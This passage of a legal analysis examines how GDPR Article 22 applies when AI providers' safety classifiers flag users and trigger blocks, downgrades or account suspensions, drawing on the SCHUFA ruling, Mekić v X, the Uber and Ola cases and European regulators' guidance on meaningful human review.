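A high confirmation rate does not prove strong reliance, because careful reviewers would also confirm most flags from a very accurate classifier. A high rate is more suspicious when most flags are wrong. In the earlier example, more than nine in ten flagged users were innocent, so reviewers who suspended 97% of those flagged could hardly have been examining the evidence. The most useful question is whether the reviewer would have restricted the user on the same evidence without seeing the flag. The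 Verwaltungsgerichtshof similarly wanted to know what else advisers considered and how much it mattered.

### Proving that someone acted on the score

Much of the national litigation since 2023 has been about proof. In July 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Munich took the view that a claimant could not obtain an injunction against automated scoring without showing a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

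The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 11 June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. The company's software could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice if a customer's score was poor. A lower court held that the credit agency had to explain the score because the agency's customers generally treated such scores as decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling, holding that the possibility of reliance on the score was not enough. It said the lower court should have identified a specific decision about the man, then asked how far the score had influenced that decision and how the decision had affected him.

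Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been more generous to claimants. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that in October 2026 the judges found that six appeal courts had required too much proof from consumers, and sent four cases back to Dresden for rehearing. Janal (2026) had written about the German case law a few weeks earlier in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. The "principle of ineffectiveness" in her title is a play on the principle that national courts must make EU rights effective.

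A suspended AI user can easily prove the suspension, but the evidence that a flag caused it is in the provider's records. If courts demand detailed proof from the user, the provider benefits from saying as little as possible. The Austrian approach also leaves out people whose flags have not yet led to a restriction. They would have no Article 22 decision to ask about, though they could still request the flag itself as part of their personal data.

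### Criticism of the judgment

Genicot welcomes the ruling but thinks it will be hard to apply, because the same score may or may not be a decision depending on how the buyer uses it. One bank may treat the score as the only criterion, while another may weigh it against other evidence. Yet the GDPR requires the agency to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, at which point it can't know how buyers will use the score.

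He suggests treating every credit score as a decision and cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. The Act requires agencies to disclose to consumers their scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores.

This objection is strong when a flag goes to another company, but weaker when a provider uses the flag itself, since the provider writes its own enforcement rules and knows what each flag can trigger. But Genicot's solution would have a serious drawback under Article 22, which does more than require disclosure. If every flag were a decision, the article would prohibit even flags that nobody acted on, unless an exception applied. The Austrian requirement of a specific decision avoids that result, but people may then learn about the scoring only after it has harmed them. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by requiring companies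 that receive its flags to tell it how they will use them.

Genicot also observes in a footnote that the CJEU seems to have swapped two of the conditions. The court discussed the seriousness of credit decisions when asking whether there was a decision, and the bank's reliance on the score when asking about the decision's effects. The swap hardly matters for loans, because recital 71 lists the refusal of online credit as an example of a covered decision.

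When an AI provider restricts a user, strong reliance on a flag shows that the flag settled the outcome, but not that the outcome was serious. A provider's software may always follow its classifier when blocking replies, yet each block may have only a trivial effect. Courts should therefore assess premises 3 and 4 separately, even though the CJEU did not need to.

### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the software blocks every reply that scores above the threshold, so it relies entirely on the score. But the classifier scored a chemistry question, not the person who asked it. The SCHUFA ruling therefore does little to help this user unless the provider also considered the account's history.

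The wording of the ruling gives some support to the user in Case B, whom the software moves to a weaker model. The ruling covers scores that determine whether someone will "implement" a contract, and the German word, *durchführt*, means to carry out or perform. A flag that changes the service under an existing subscription may therefore be a decision even though the subscription continues. The objection in Case A also applies here if a single prompt triggers the switch, but not if flags on the account keep the user on the weaker model for weeks, because the provider has then evaluated the user.

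The pending Austrian case on online retailers may help to show whether worse service can count as a significant effect. CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules* explains that the CJEU must decide whether refusing a shopper payment by instalments because of a score significantly affects them. Like the user in Case B, the shopper may still get a contract, but on less convenient terms.

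Case C fits the SCHUFA reasoning best of the three cases. Two months of flags amount to an assessment of how the user behaves, and the software suspends the account whenever the total reaches the threshold. The decision probably occurs when that happens, since no individual flag settles the outcome.

Because the software also carries out the suspension, the user can challenge the suspension directly. They would need the SCHUFA argument if the provider had an employee approve suspensions and then claimed that the employee had made the decision. A court could then ask the same questions about the employee that the Austrian courts asked about the AMAS advisers.

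### An Austrian precedent for Cases D and E

On 17 October 2023 a man applied online for an energy contract through an agent. Within a minute the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, sent one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. Its software had fetched a score from the credit agency KSV1870 and apparently rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more, with higher scores being worse. The man said his was 403. The supplier told him to direct any questions to KSV1870, whose privacy policy stated that its business partner alone made the assessment.

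Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found that Article 22(1) applied to both companies. The supplier had decided to reject the man, and KSV1870 had supplied the score that was the decisive criterion, and perhaps the only one. KSV1870 objected that it had produced the score before the SCHUFA judgment, but the authority replied that the CJEU's interpretation applies retroactively. AI providers could not use that defence for flags from before December 2023 either.

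The supplier could rely on the contract exception because it received at least 6,000 applications a month and could not realistically check them by hand. KSV1870 had no contract with the man and was not seeking one, and neither consent nor any law authorised its scoring. The authority therefore prohibited KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. It also ordered both companies to give him an explanation within four weeks. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* argues that the case confirms that a credit agency can itself be the controller making an automated decision.

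The researcher in Case E also received a rejection within a minute. The Datenschutzbehörde treated that speed as evidence because nobody could check the documents, query a database, reach a decision and write a message that quickly. If the AI provider runs all the checks itself, the rejection is its own automated decision and the researcher doesn't need the SCHUFA argument. But if the provider buys a background score from a specialist firm and rejects everyone beyond a cut-off, that firm is in KSV1870's position.

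### Case D: who answers for a shared flag?

Case D has the same three-party structure as SCHUFA, with the developer of the tutoring app in the bank's position and a pupil in OQ's. Without the reasons for the flag, the developer has little to weigh against it. If the developer closes the account because of the flag alone, it draws strongly on the flag by almost any standard.

Unlike a lender, which can't recalculate a SCHUFA score, an app developer can often read the flagged conversation in its own records. If the tutoring company does this and keeps many flagged accounts open, the flag is not decisive. But the company has a commercial reason to skip the review, because closing one pupil's account is safer than risking that the provider cuts off the entire app. If the provider's terms required the developer to close every flagged account, the provider could hardly claim that it was only giving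 information.

The precedents do not settle the harder question of who the controller is. The Wiesbaden court's question to the CJEU described one controller sending a score to another, and KSV1870 accepted that it was the controller of its database. But an AI provider would probably call itself a processor, as Anthropic does.

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of processing counts as the controller for that processing, whatever it is labelled. A provider that scans tutoring sessions under its own usage rules, to prevent misuse of its own model, has determined both. It may still be a processor when it generates answers to the pupil's homework questions, so it can have both roles in a single exchange.

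The developer is a controller for closing the account, since it decides who may use its app. Responsibility for the flag depends on how the two companies have arranged the screening:

| Arrangement | Controller for the flag | Who must explain the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The provider flags users under its own rules, and the developer decides what to do | Provider | Provider |
| The two companies jointly decide the purpose and method of the screening | Both | Either, at the user's choice |
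| The developer sets the rules, and the provider only runs the software for it | Developer | Developer |

The first arrangement matches the facts of Case D most closely. Each company would then answer for its own part, as in the Austrian energy case. The developer would have to explain why it closed the account and how it uses flags, and the provider would have to explain how it arrived at this flag. The second arrangement is joint control under Article 26, which lets the user exercise their rights against either company. Joint control would be more plausible if the companies had designed a common scheme for flags and account closures than if the developer had merely accepted the provider's standard terms.

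Even with the responsibilities settled, the pupil may struggle to get an answer. The provider knows the pupil only by a code, which the pupil probably doesn't know. Article 11 allows a controller that can't identify someone to decline an access request until that person supplies enough information to be identified. The developer would therefore have to give the pupil the code or forward the request with the code attached. Otherwise each company could send the pupil to the other, as happened to the energy customer. Article 11 does not suspend Article 22, so a prohibited flag would still be unlawful even if the provider didn't know the pupil's name.

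A more serious problem for the provider could be that it usually has no contract with the pupil, whose agreement is with the tutoring company. On the Austrian authority's reasoning, the tutoring company might be allowed to close the account automatically while the provider was prohibited from producing the flag that led to the closure. The provider could avoid this by making sure that developers assess the conversations themselves, so that its flag was no longer decisive. It would not help for the provider to block the pupil's code, because the block would be its own automated decision about someone with whom it had no contract.

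The same problem would arise if AI providers shared lists of banned users. Genicot expects the judgment to affect any situation where one organisation uses a score or profile produced by another. If a second provider refused everyone on the list, the first provider's entries would be decisive for people who may not know the list exists. The first provider would also have to find out how each recipient used the list before it could know which of its entries were decisions.

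## Whether losing access to an AI model is a significant effect

Even if a provider's software follows a flag every time, Article 22 applies only if the decision has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR defines neither phrase. The main guidance is WP251, which the EU's data protection regulators adopted in final form in 2018. Courts quote it, although it does not bind them.

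### What the regulators count as serious

Under WP251, a decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The regulators' examples include cancelling a contract, refusing a social benefit and refusing entry to a country.

A similarly significant effect has to be great or important enough to deserve attention. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the Amsterdam District Court, set out the regulators' criteria in a dispute between a user and X, formerly Twitter. The decision must have the potential to:

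- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent effect on them; or
- at the extreme, exclude people or discriminate against them.

The word "potential" helps users because they need not show that the harm has already happened. But the criteria are too loose to apply one at a time. If a provider permanently removed a user's choice of colour scheme, for example, nobody would call the effect significant. It makes more sense to weigh the criteria together, which is roughly how the same court had dealt with drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, the judges in those cases considered the sensitivity of the data, whether the effect was temporary or lasting, its influence on the drivers' conduct or choices, and how much money was at stake.

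The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* that an automated account ban may be significant for one user and not for another, depending on the service, the user and what they use it for. It gives a ban that causes financial loss as an example of a significant effect. A prompt that nudges users to reconsider their behaviour is unlikely to have such an effect. This advice carries no authority in the EU, and the UK has since amended its own version of Article 22, but the ICO was interpreting wording that came from the GDPR.

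### Does ending a paid contract count by itself?

A paying user's simplest argument that Article 22 applies is that they lost a contract. If a provider's software permanently bans a subscriber and ends the subscription, the user loses a contractual right, and regulators list the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. On that reading, the user does not have to prove that they depended on the model.

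Article 22 attaches no qualifier to "legal effects", so its wording favours the subscriber even if the cancelled subscription cost only two euros. One objection is that the rule was written with loans and jobs in mind. A court could also insist on some minimum of seriousness, because the phrase "similarly significantly" implies that legal effects are significant too. The CJEU has not settled the matter. Its *Dun & Bradstreet* case arose from the refusal of a phone contract worth ten euros a month, but nobody asked the court whether that refusal was significant.

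A provider might also argue that its terms let it suspend anyone, so a suspended user loses no right. A Dutch judge rejected such a term in July 2024. According to *Shadowbanned on X*, X's terms allowed it to suspend paid services for any reason and without notice. The judge found this unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on it, and did not accept the fight against child abuse material as a justification. A term that allowed suspension only for listed breaches would be more likely to be upheld. But even a valid termination ends the contract, which is a legal effect. A suspension of a day or two is harder to classify, because the contract continues and the user loses only a small part of what they paid for.

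Free users also accept terms of service, so closing a free account ends a contract. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content protects some consumers who supply personal data instead of money. But providers usually promise free users very little. A court that required a minimum level of seriousness would probably apply that threshold to free accounts first.

Applicants who are refused access have no contract to lose, so under the prevailing view that Helbing reports, they must show a similarly significant effect rather than a legal one. Austria's data protection authority applied Article 22 to the man whom an energy supplier turned away within a minute, but he was trying to buy electricity. Most applicants for restricted AI capabilities would find it harder to claim a comparable need.

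### Mekić v X

The closest precedent for a wrongly triggered safety classifier is the case in which the Amsterdam court applied the WP251 criteria. According to Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and doctoral researcher, paid for an X Premium subscription. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of European plans to scan private messages for child abuse images. The headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system marked the post as a possible breach of the company's child abuse policy, and X's software hid his account and posts from search results.

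X did not tell Mekić about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users who had searched for him and could not find him. Five days later X reviewed the restriction, concluded that it was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. Mekić had meanwhile asked X for his data and for an explanation of any automated decision. X replied a month later by referring him to parts of its privacy policy.

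The court held that the restriction had significantly affected him. It made him harder to find and reduced his reach, which affected his employment because he used the account to promote himself professionally. The court also considered the possible consequences grave. If X linked him to child abuse and reported him to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material, the clearinghouse could file a complaint against him and he might no longer be able to enter the United States.

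The second reason is weaker than it looks, because elsewhere in the same judgment the court rejected Mekić's claim that X had reported him. X denied it, and his only evidence was a post by Elon Musk. So the court gave weight to the possible consequences of a report that, as far as it knew, had never been made. WP251 does mention potential effects, but almost any flag could lead to serious harm if one imagines enough further steps. The point about work is stronger, although the court cited no lost client or income. It apparently thought that five days of reduced visibility were enough for someone who used the account professionally. That is a low threshold, and a freelancer suspended by an AI provider would want to rely on it.

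The court based its finding on significance alone and did not treat the restriction as a legal effect, even though Mekić was a paying customer. It accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform and could restrict the account while it investigated, but did not discuss which exception in Article 22 permitted this. It faulted X for failing to provide information, and gave it one month to answer the access request in full, explain the automated decision and disclose Mekić's reputation scores, labels and moderation log, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

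Mekić also won a parallel case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediary services. Leerssen (2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*) believes this case led to the first award of damages under the DSA.

X appealed against the data protection ruling, but on 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirmed the claimant's right to almost everything and left the daily penalty in force, according to the Dutch law firm BarentsKrans. The appeal was about trade secrets, and ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes a long argument over how much of its moderation notes X could black out. The finding on significance therefore remains the view of a single lower court. The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the appeal ruling applied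 the right of access to one set of facts and did not reinterpret that right.

### The Ghent ruling and the EDPB's guidelines

The Belgian court in Ghent that ruled on Meta's treatment of the politician Tom Vandendriessche made a distinction that the Amsterdam court did not have to make. It held that the shadow ban had a significant effect because it limited the reach of a politician's messages, but that the removal of individual messages did not. The finding on removals is the closest ruling against a significant effect, and the distinction suggests that losing one item matters less than being restricted across a whole service.

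IRIS Merlin (2025) adds that the Ghent court would not let Vandendriessche invoke freedom of expression directly against Meta, because that right binds the state, not private companies. The right could only influence how judges interpret open standards in private law, such as good faith. An AI user who argued that a ban restricted their freedom to seek information would face the same obstacle, which is one reason data protection law is so important in such cases.

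The EDPB's Guidelines 3/2025, on how the GDPR and the DSA interact, cover automated moderation. Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* summarises the consultation draft of September 2025, under which a platform's suspension of accounts or removal of content may be a decision based solely on automated processing under Article 22(1). Under the draft, a platform that does this without human involvement needs an exception and additional safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025* records that the EDPB adopted a final version on 17 September 2026.

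Under the draft, suspension and removal "may" both be Article 22 decisions, but a platform or court still has to assess how seriously the measure affects the person. This is consistent with the Ghent court's distinction. The EDPB is firmer that the DSA does not override the GDPR, and that users whose accounts are suspended under the DSA's rules on misuse keep all their rights under data protection law. An AI provider therefore could not defeat an Article 22 complaint by showing that it had followed the DSA's procedures. Much of what people do with AI models falls outside the DSA's platform rules, which cover services that store users' information and spread it to the public. Article 22 applies directly to a private conversation with a model, while the guidelines help only by analogy.

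The draft also warns that even small error rates on very large platforms can affect tens of thousands of users, an emphasis that EDRi (2025) welcomed. The same is true of AI providers, but Article 22 concerns a decision's effect on a single person, and losing one answer is no more significant for that person when thousands of others lose one too.

### How much does an AI account matter?

The best argument that losing access is a significant effect is that it can disrupt paid work. A freelance programmer who relies on a model to deliver code may miss deadlines within days of a ban. The Amsterdam court found that the effect on Mekić was significant because he used X professionally, even though he lost only visibility, while a suspended AI user loses the whole service. Providers can reply that the programmer's position differs from that of Uber drivers, because the Uber app found the drivers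 their customers, while a model is only a tool and the programmer still has clients and skills without it.

People who lose access to one model can also switch to another, since several companies sell capable general-purpose models and opening an account takes minutes. For someone who uses a model to draft emails or plan holidays, I think this makes the loss insignificant, and a court would probably agree. The argument is less convincing for people who have built a workflow around one model's features, or who need a capability that every major provider restricts. Switching also may not help someone whose ordinary work triggers classifiers, such as a toxicologist, because another company's classifiers may well flag the same questions.

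Losing access is a more significant effect if the user cannot recover stored work. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that reviews social media moderation, argues in comments reported by Gript that a ban can cut people off from friends, precious memories and sometimes a crucial source of income. People rarely depend on an AI account to keep in touch with friends, but it may hold months of research notes or unfinished code. Anthropic's policy of letting banned consumers log in to export their data would remove much of this harm. A provider that locks users out completely has a weaker case that the effect is not significant.

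The stigma of a misuse label depends on who learns of it. A flag for weapons research that never leaves the provider's records may be unpleasant to discover, but it does the user no harm beyond the restriction. The effect is quite different if the provider passes the label on. The Amsterdam court worried about a report to the American clearinghouse, though nobody had shown that the report existed. Anthropic regularly sends reports to the clearinghouse, some of them because of a classifier's estimate. If software alone decided to send such a report about an innocent user, the effect could be far worse than losing the account. The ICO likewise treats reporting someone to the police as generally more serious than a nudge.

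A loss of access is less likely to count as significant if it is brief and easy to reverse, provided that users can actually regain access. X lifted Mekić's restriction after five days without his having to appeal, yet the court still found it significant. Only about one in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeds, so an appeal form does not make a ban temporary. A provider that relied on restoration as a defence would need evidence of how quickly it corrects its mistakes.

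### Cases A, B, D and E

The effect in **Case A** is almost certainly not significant. The user has lost one answer but keeps the account and can ask again or look elsewhere, much like the politician whose individual messages Meta removed. The effect could conceivably be significant if someone urgently needed the answer, for instance about a suspected poisoning, but they could normally call a doctor or an emergency line.

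Whether **Case B** is a significant effect depends on how long the switch to a weaker model lasts and whether the user is told. A labelled switch for one conversation is hardly more serious than Case A. If the switch lasts for weeks and the subscription promised the stronger model, the user can argue that the provider has withheld part of what they bought. Secrecy makes the effect worse, because the usual answer, that the user can move to a rival service, assumes they know they have a reason to leave. A consultant who unknowingly relied on poorer answers for a month could suffer more than one whom the provider had openly suspended. A long, undisclosed switch is arguably a significant effect, though no ruling deals with a very similar case.

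In **Case D**, the relevant effect is what the tutoring company does to the pupil, since the CJEU judged SCHUFA's scores by what the banks did with them. WP251 mentions access to education, but its example is university admission, and a pupil can usually find another tutoring app. I expect the claim to fail if the app is optional and to succeed if a school requires its pupils to use it. If the family pays, closing the account also ends a contract. If the pupil is a minor, a court would be less patient with the companies, because under Recital 71 such measures should not concern a child.

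**Case E** could go either way. The researcher keeps an ordinary account, and the provider has refused only an extra capability that they never had. But the regulators treat decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity as significant, and a researcher who cannot do a client's work without the capability is in a similar position. They would need evidence, such as a lost contract or similar refusals from other providers. The claim is weak if freely available tools can do the same work, even if they are slower.

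### Case C, one fact at a time

For a hobbyist who pays for the account, a one-day suspension is an inconvenience. A permanent ban would still have only a modest effect on the hobbyist's life, but the provider would have ended a contract, so the hobbyist could claim a legal effect. For a freelancer, the effect of a one-day suspension depends on timing. It doesn't matter on a Sunday, but the freelancer may lose a client if it falls just before a deadline.

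| | One day | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hobbyist** | Very unlikely to qualify | Probably qualifies, because the contract ends |
| **Freelancer** | Possible if the timing causes real loss | Very likely to qualify on both grounds |

If the accounts were free, the permanently banned hobbyist's case for a significant effect would become doubtful, because the contract argument would be much weaker. The freelancer's case would weaken only a little, since it depends mainly on their work. Access to saved files matters to both, and losing it could make even a short suspension serious if the freelancer had to deliver the files that day.

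The provider usually doesn't know which of these people it is suspending. It has to check its system against Article 22 in advance, but the answer depends on facts that only the user has. A business subscription or heavy use during working hours gives some clues, but with tens of thousands of bans a day, the provider has to assume that some of the users depend on their accounts. It could keep automatic suspensions short and have people decide on permanent bans.

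Courts may disagree about whether such an assumption is enough to establish a breach. The Amsterdam court accepted possible effects, but in June 2026 the Austrian Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked how a specific decision had affected the man who complained. Evidence of actual harm, such as emails from disappointed clients, could therefore help a suspended freelancer's case.

### Can many small blocks add up?

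Anthropic's first classifier wrongly flagged 26% of expert-level questions. At that rate, a chemist who asks 50 such questions a week would get 13 refusals. No single refusal would matter much, but over a year the model would be close to useless for that part of the chemist's work, even though nobody had suspended the account.

The wording of Article 22 makes it hard to count the effects of many refusals together, because it refers to "a decision" and each refusal is a separate decision about a separate prompt. It would also be strange if the 400th refusal were unlawful when the 399th was lawful. The provider could not tell in advance which refusal would make the combined effect significant, and the chemist could not say which one to challenge.

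There are two ways around this. The first applies if flags on the account have made the classifier stricter towards this user. The decision to examine is then the stricter setting, and the refusals are its effects. The Ghent ruling supports this approach, because the court treated Meta's shadow ban as a single measure even though it worked by cutting the reach of one post after another. SCHUFA also supports it, because the CJEU did not want companies to escape Article 22 by splitting a decision into parts.

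The argument is much harder to make if the account plays no role and the classifier reacts only to chemistry. The provider has set one threshold for everybody, and the chemist is affected more than others because of their subject. Even if the threshold counts as a decision with a prolonged effect on chemists, it is a decision about a product, which people made before the chemist typed anything, so I doubt that Article 22 covers it. The chemist would have a better claim if the provider counted the refusals against the account, as the software in Case C does.

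## Human involvement before and after a restriction

Suppose the software in Case C passes the account to an employee, who decides whether to suspend it. If the employee really makes the decision, the suspension is not based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 does not apply. If instead the software suspends the account at once and an employee reviews it a week later because the user complained, the suspension was automated, and Article 22 applies if its effect is serious enough. The later review is then one of the safeguards the provider owes the user.

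A company could use "human review" to describe human involvement either before or after a restriction. But having a good appeals team does not show that the company takes no automated decisions, because people who hear appeals become involved only after the decision.

Human involvement before a restriction can also affect a user's right to an explanation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that this right, under Article 15(1)(h), applies only to solely automated decisions. On that reading, a provider that can present a weak review as a real one escapes both the prohibition on such decisions and the duty to explain. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that people also need an explanation when an employee takes the final decision with crucial help from an algorithm.

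### The test for involvement beforehand

Under WP251, the EU regulators' guidance, a person's oversight of a decision must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A decision is not solely automated if someone reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

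These requirements are demanding for an AI provider. A moderator who can ban an account alone but needs a supervisor's permission to clear one lacks full authority over the decision. A moderator who can't distinguish a toxicology student's question from a poisoner's isn't competent to judge either. The relevant data must surely include the rest of the conversation, since the flagged sentence may come from a novel the user is editing.

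Even reviewers with authority and competence may need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system and when not to. The Future of Privacy Forum draws this lesson from disputes over Dutch gun licence applicants, Austrian jobseekers and a Portuguese university's exam-monitoring software. An override button would therefore do little to show meaningful human involvement if the provider has not explained to staff when to use it.

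The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has produced the most detailed guidance. It discussed its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), with other European regulators, so the draft is a fair guide to how they might think. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft required assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The regulator published the final version in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* adds that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take as inputs, so an employee who only checks the classifier's calculations would not meet the requirement.

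The ICO gives an example close to Case C. A social media service uses a tool that estimates whether an account is a bot, and the tool disables every account that scores above a set confidence level. No person is involved, so the decision is solely automated. It would not be solely automated if a person weighed the score together with other information before acting. The example still fits the EU text, although the UK has since loosened its rule.

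According to the ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, software that removes links exactly matching a list of known abuse pages does not make solely automated decisions, because people have already judged every link on the list. This reasoning does not seem to cover a classifier, which estimates whether new content that nobody has judged breaks a rule. The employees who wrote the rules and chose the threshold did not decide that a particular user had broken a rule, although a provider could argue that their work means people are involved in every classifier decision.

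The ICO groups perceptual hash matching, which can recognise altered copies of an image, with classifiers. Matching uploads against known abuse images may therefore count as an automated decision if the software judges how similar two images are, rather than looking only for exact copies.

### Uber's two reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola. One examined closely what Uber's human reviewers had done. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told all four that the decision was final, but told only one what the suspicious behaviour had been.

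Uber denied that software had made these decisions. It said that a program called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that the two had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account. The District Court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human involvement.

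Uber could not show the Court of Appeal what its reviewers had contributed in these particular cases. For three of the drivers, it did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, reports that the team had worked remotely from Kraków and that Uber had not made its members' qualifications clear. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", which meant that Uber had breached Article 22.

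The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, which the court found enough to make real human involvement plausible. That is generous to Uber, since an interview can take place after the outcome has been decided. But the interview was at least evidence about this driver's case, unlike the protocols, which showed only what should have happened.

The two courts applied much the same test and differed mainly over how much proof they required. An AI provider that relies on human reviewers should therefore expect to show what the reviewers opened, how long they spent on it, why they agreed with the flag and how often they overruled one. WP251 already advises controllers to record in their impact assessments how much humans are involved and at what stage. A provider could also do what Uber did for the fourth driver and write to the user about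 the flagged conversations before suspending the account. Writing first would alert some attackers that the provider had noticed them, so it suits a slow accumulation of minor flags better than a suspected weapons plot.

The Ola case concerned a "fraud probability score", which is close to a behavioural flag. The court ordered Ola to explain how it calculated the score. The court limited the right to an explanation to Article 22 decisions, so it must have regarded the score as one. Eight months later, the CJEU took a similar view of credit scores.

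### What SCHUFA leaves of the defence

When the Amsterdam court ruled, a company whose reviewers passed the WP251 test had a good defence to an Article 22 claim. That defence is weaker after SCHUFA, because the provider now has to defeat two arguments. A suspended user can still argue that the review was empty. Even a user who accepts that the employee was qualified, had authority and read the file can now argue that the employee drew strongly on the flag.

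Three employees might handle suspensions in Case C differently. Anna sees an account number, the total of its flags and two buttons. She gets through 300 accounts an hour, or one every 12 seconds, so she can't be considering much. Ben reads the flagged passages with the score displayed above them, and suspends the account unless he notices something wrong. Chloe reads the conversations before she sees the score, checks whether the user has mentioned a profession or a purpose, and writes down which rule they broke.

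Anna's work is a formality and Chloe's is not, but Ben's case is difficult and probably common. He has the authority and competence to clear the account, and may consider all the data, so he arguably passes the WP251 test. But he starts by assuming the flag is right, and needs a reason to depart from it. If he rarely finds one, the flag determines most of his decisions.

The provider can change this through its instructions. If Ben must find a breach in the conversations before he suspends anyone, and may not cite the score as a reason, the account stays open in an unclear case. Under the old instructions, Ben would have suspended it. To decide when review is more than a formality, a court could usefully ask what happens when the reviewer isn't sure.

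Software can also influence a decision by determining how closely people examine a case. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials scrutinised some groups more than others. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but before a court could hear a legal challenge, it promised to stop using the tool. Palmiotto argues that legal categories based on "solely" automated decisions miss many systems of this kind, which influence officials without replacing them.

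An AI provider could easily build a similar system. Its software might send accounts with high scores to a fast queue, where employees have one minute to review each account, and send the rest to specialists who have half an hour. Employees would make every decision, but an innocent user's chance of keeping their account would depend heavily on the queue. If nearly everyone in the fast queue lost their account, a user in that queue would have a good argument under SCHUFA that the score had been decisive.

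### The steps of a review afterwards

Article 22(3) gives users their three rights without setting out a procedure for exercising them. Combined with Recital 71, WP251 and the GDPR's general rules on requests, it implies roughly these steps:

1. **Notice.** The provider tells the user that it has restricted the account and that software made the decision. Paragraph 3 does not mention notice, but nobody can contest a restriction they don't know about. X never told Danny Mekić that it had hidden his posts.
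2. **A way to reply.** WP251 requires a simple way to exercise these rights. The user must be able to reach the form while locked out, and to say something on it, such as that they teach toxicology.
3. **A reviewer who can reverse the result.** This person needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including whatever the user has added.
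4. **A reasoned outcome.** Recital 71 refers to an explanation of the decision reached after the assessment. The ICO's guidance on decisions authorised by law is more specific, and requires the organisation to tell the person in writing what steps it took and what it concluded.
5. **Suitable timing.** Under Article 12(3), a controller must report what it has done about a request without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many.

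The reviewer must consider the decision afresh. Confirming that the number of flags exceeded the threshold isn't enough, because the user may be arguing that the flags were wrong. The reviewer must also see any explanation the user submits.

A month is a long time for a freelancer with a deadline, so "without undue delay" should mean less than that when the provider knows someone relies on the account for work. No ruling appears to fix a period for AI accounts. A provider could ask on the appeal form whether the user is losing income, and deal with those cases first. Some people would lie, but letting them jump the queue would do little harm.

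People also need to know about these rights to use them. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch regulator did not know they had a right to human intervention. A notice that says a user has "violated our policies" and links to those policies does not tell the user about this right.

### Can the block come before the review?

Article 22(3) assumes that software decides first and the person affected obtains human intervention afterwards. So a provider may restrict someone immediately and review the decision later, as long as either an exception in Article 22(2) covers the automated decision or the decision's effect is too small for Article 22 to apply. The later review does not make the original decision a human one, and it can't make a decision lawful if it needed an exception and had none.

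The 2026 fine against Uber shows that a temporary restriction can count as an automated decision even if a human reviews the case before the restriction becomes permanent. The CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that even temporary deactivations for suspected fraud were automated decisions, because no human had taken part. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's reply that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. That review may be why the CNIL's list of automated decisions includes permanent deactivations for low ratings but not for fraud.

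Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said that the decisions affecting drivers' incomes "should have been looked at first by a human being". Her remark doesn't necessarily apply every time a provider blocks a single chatbot answer.

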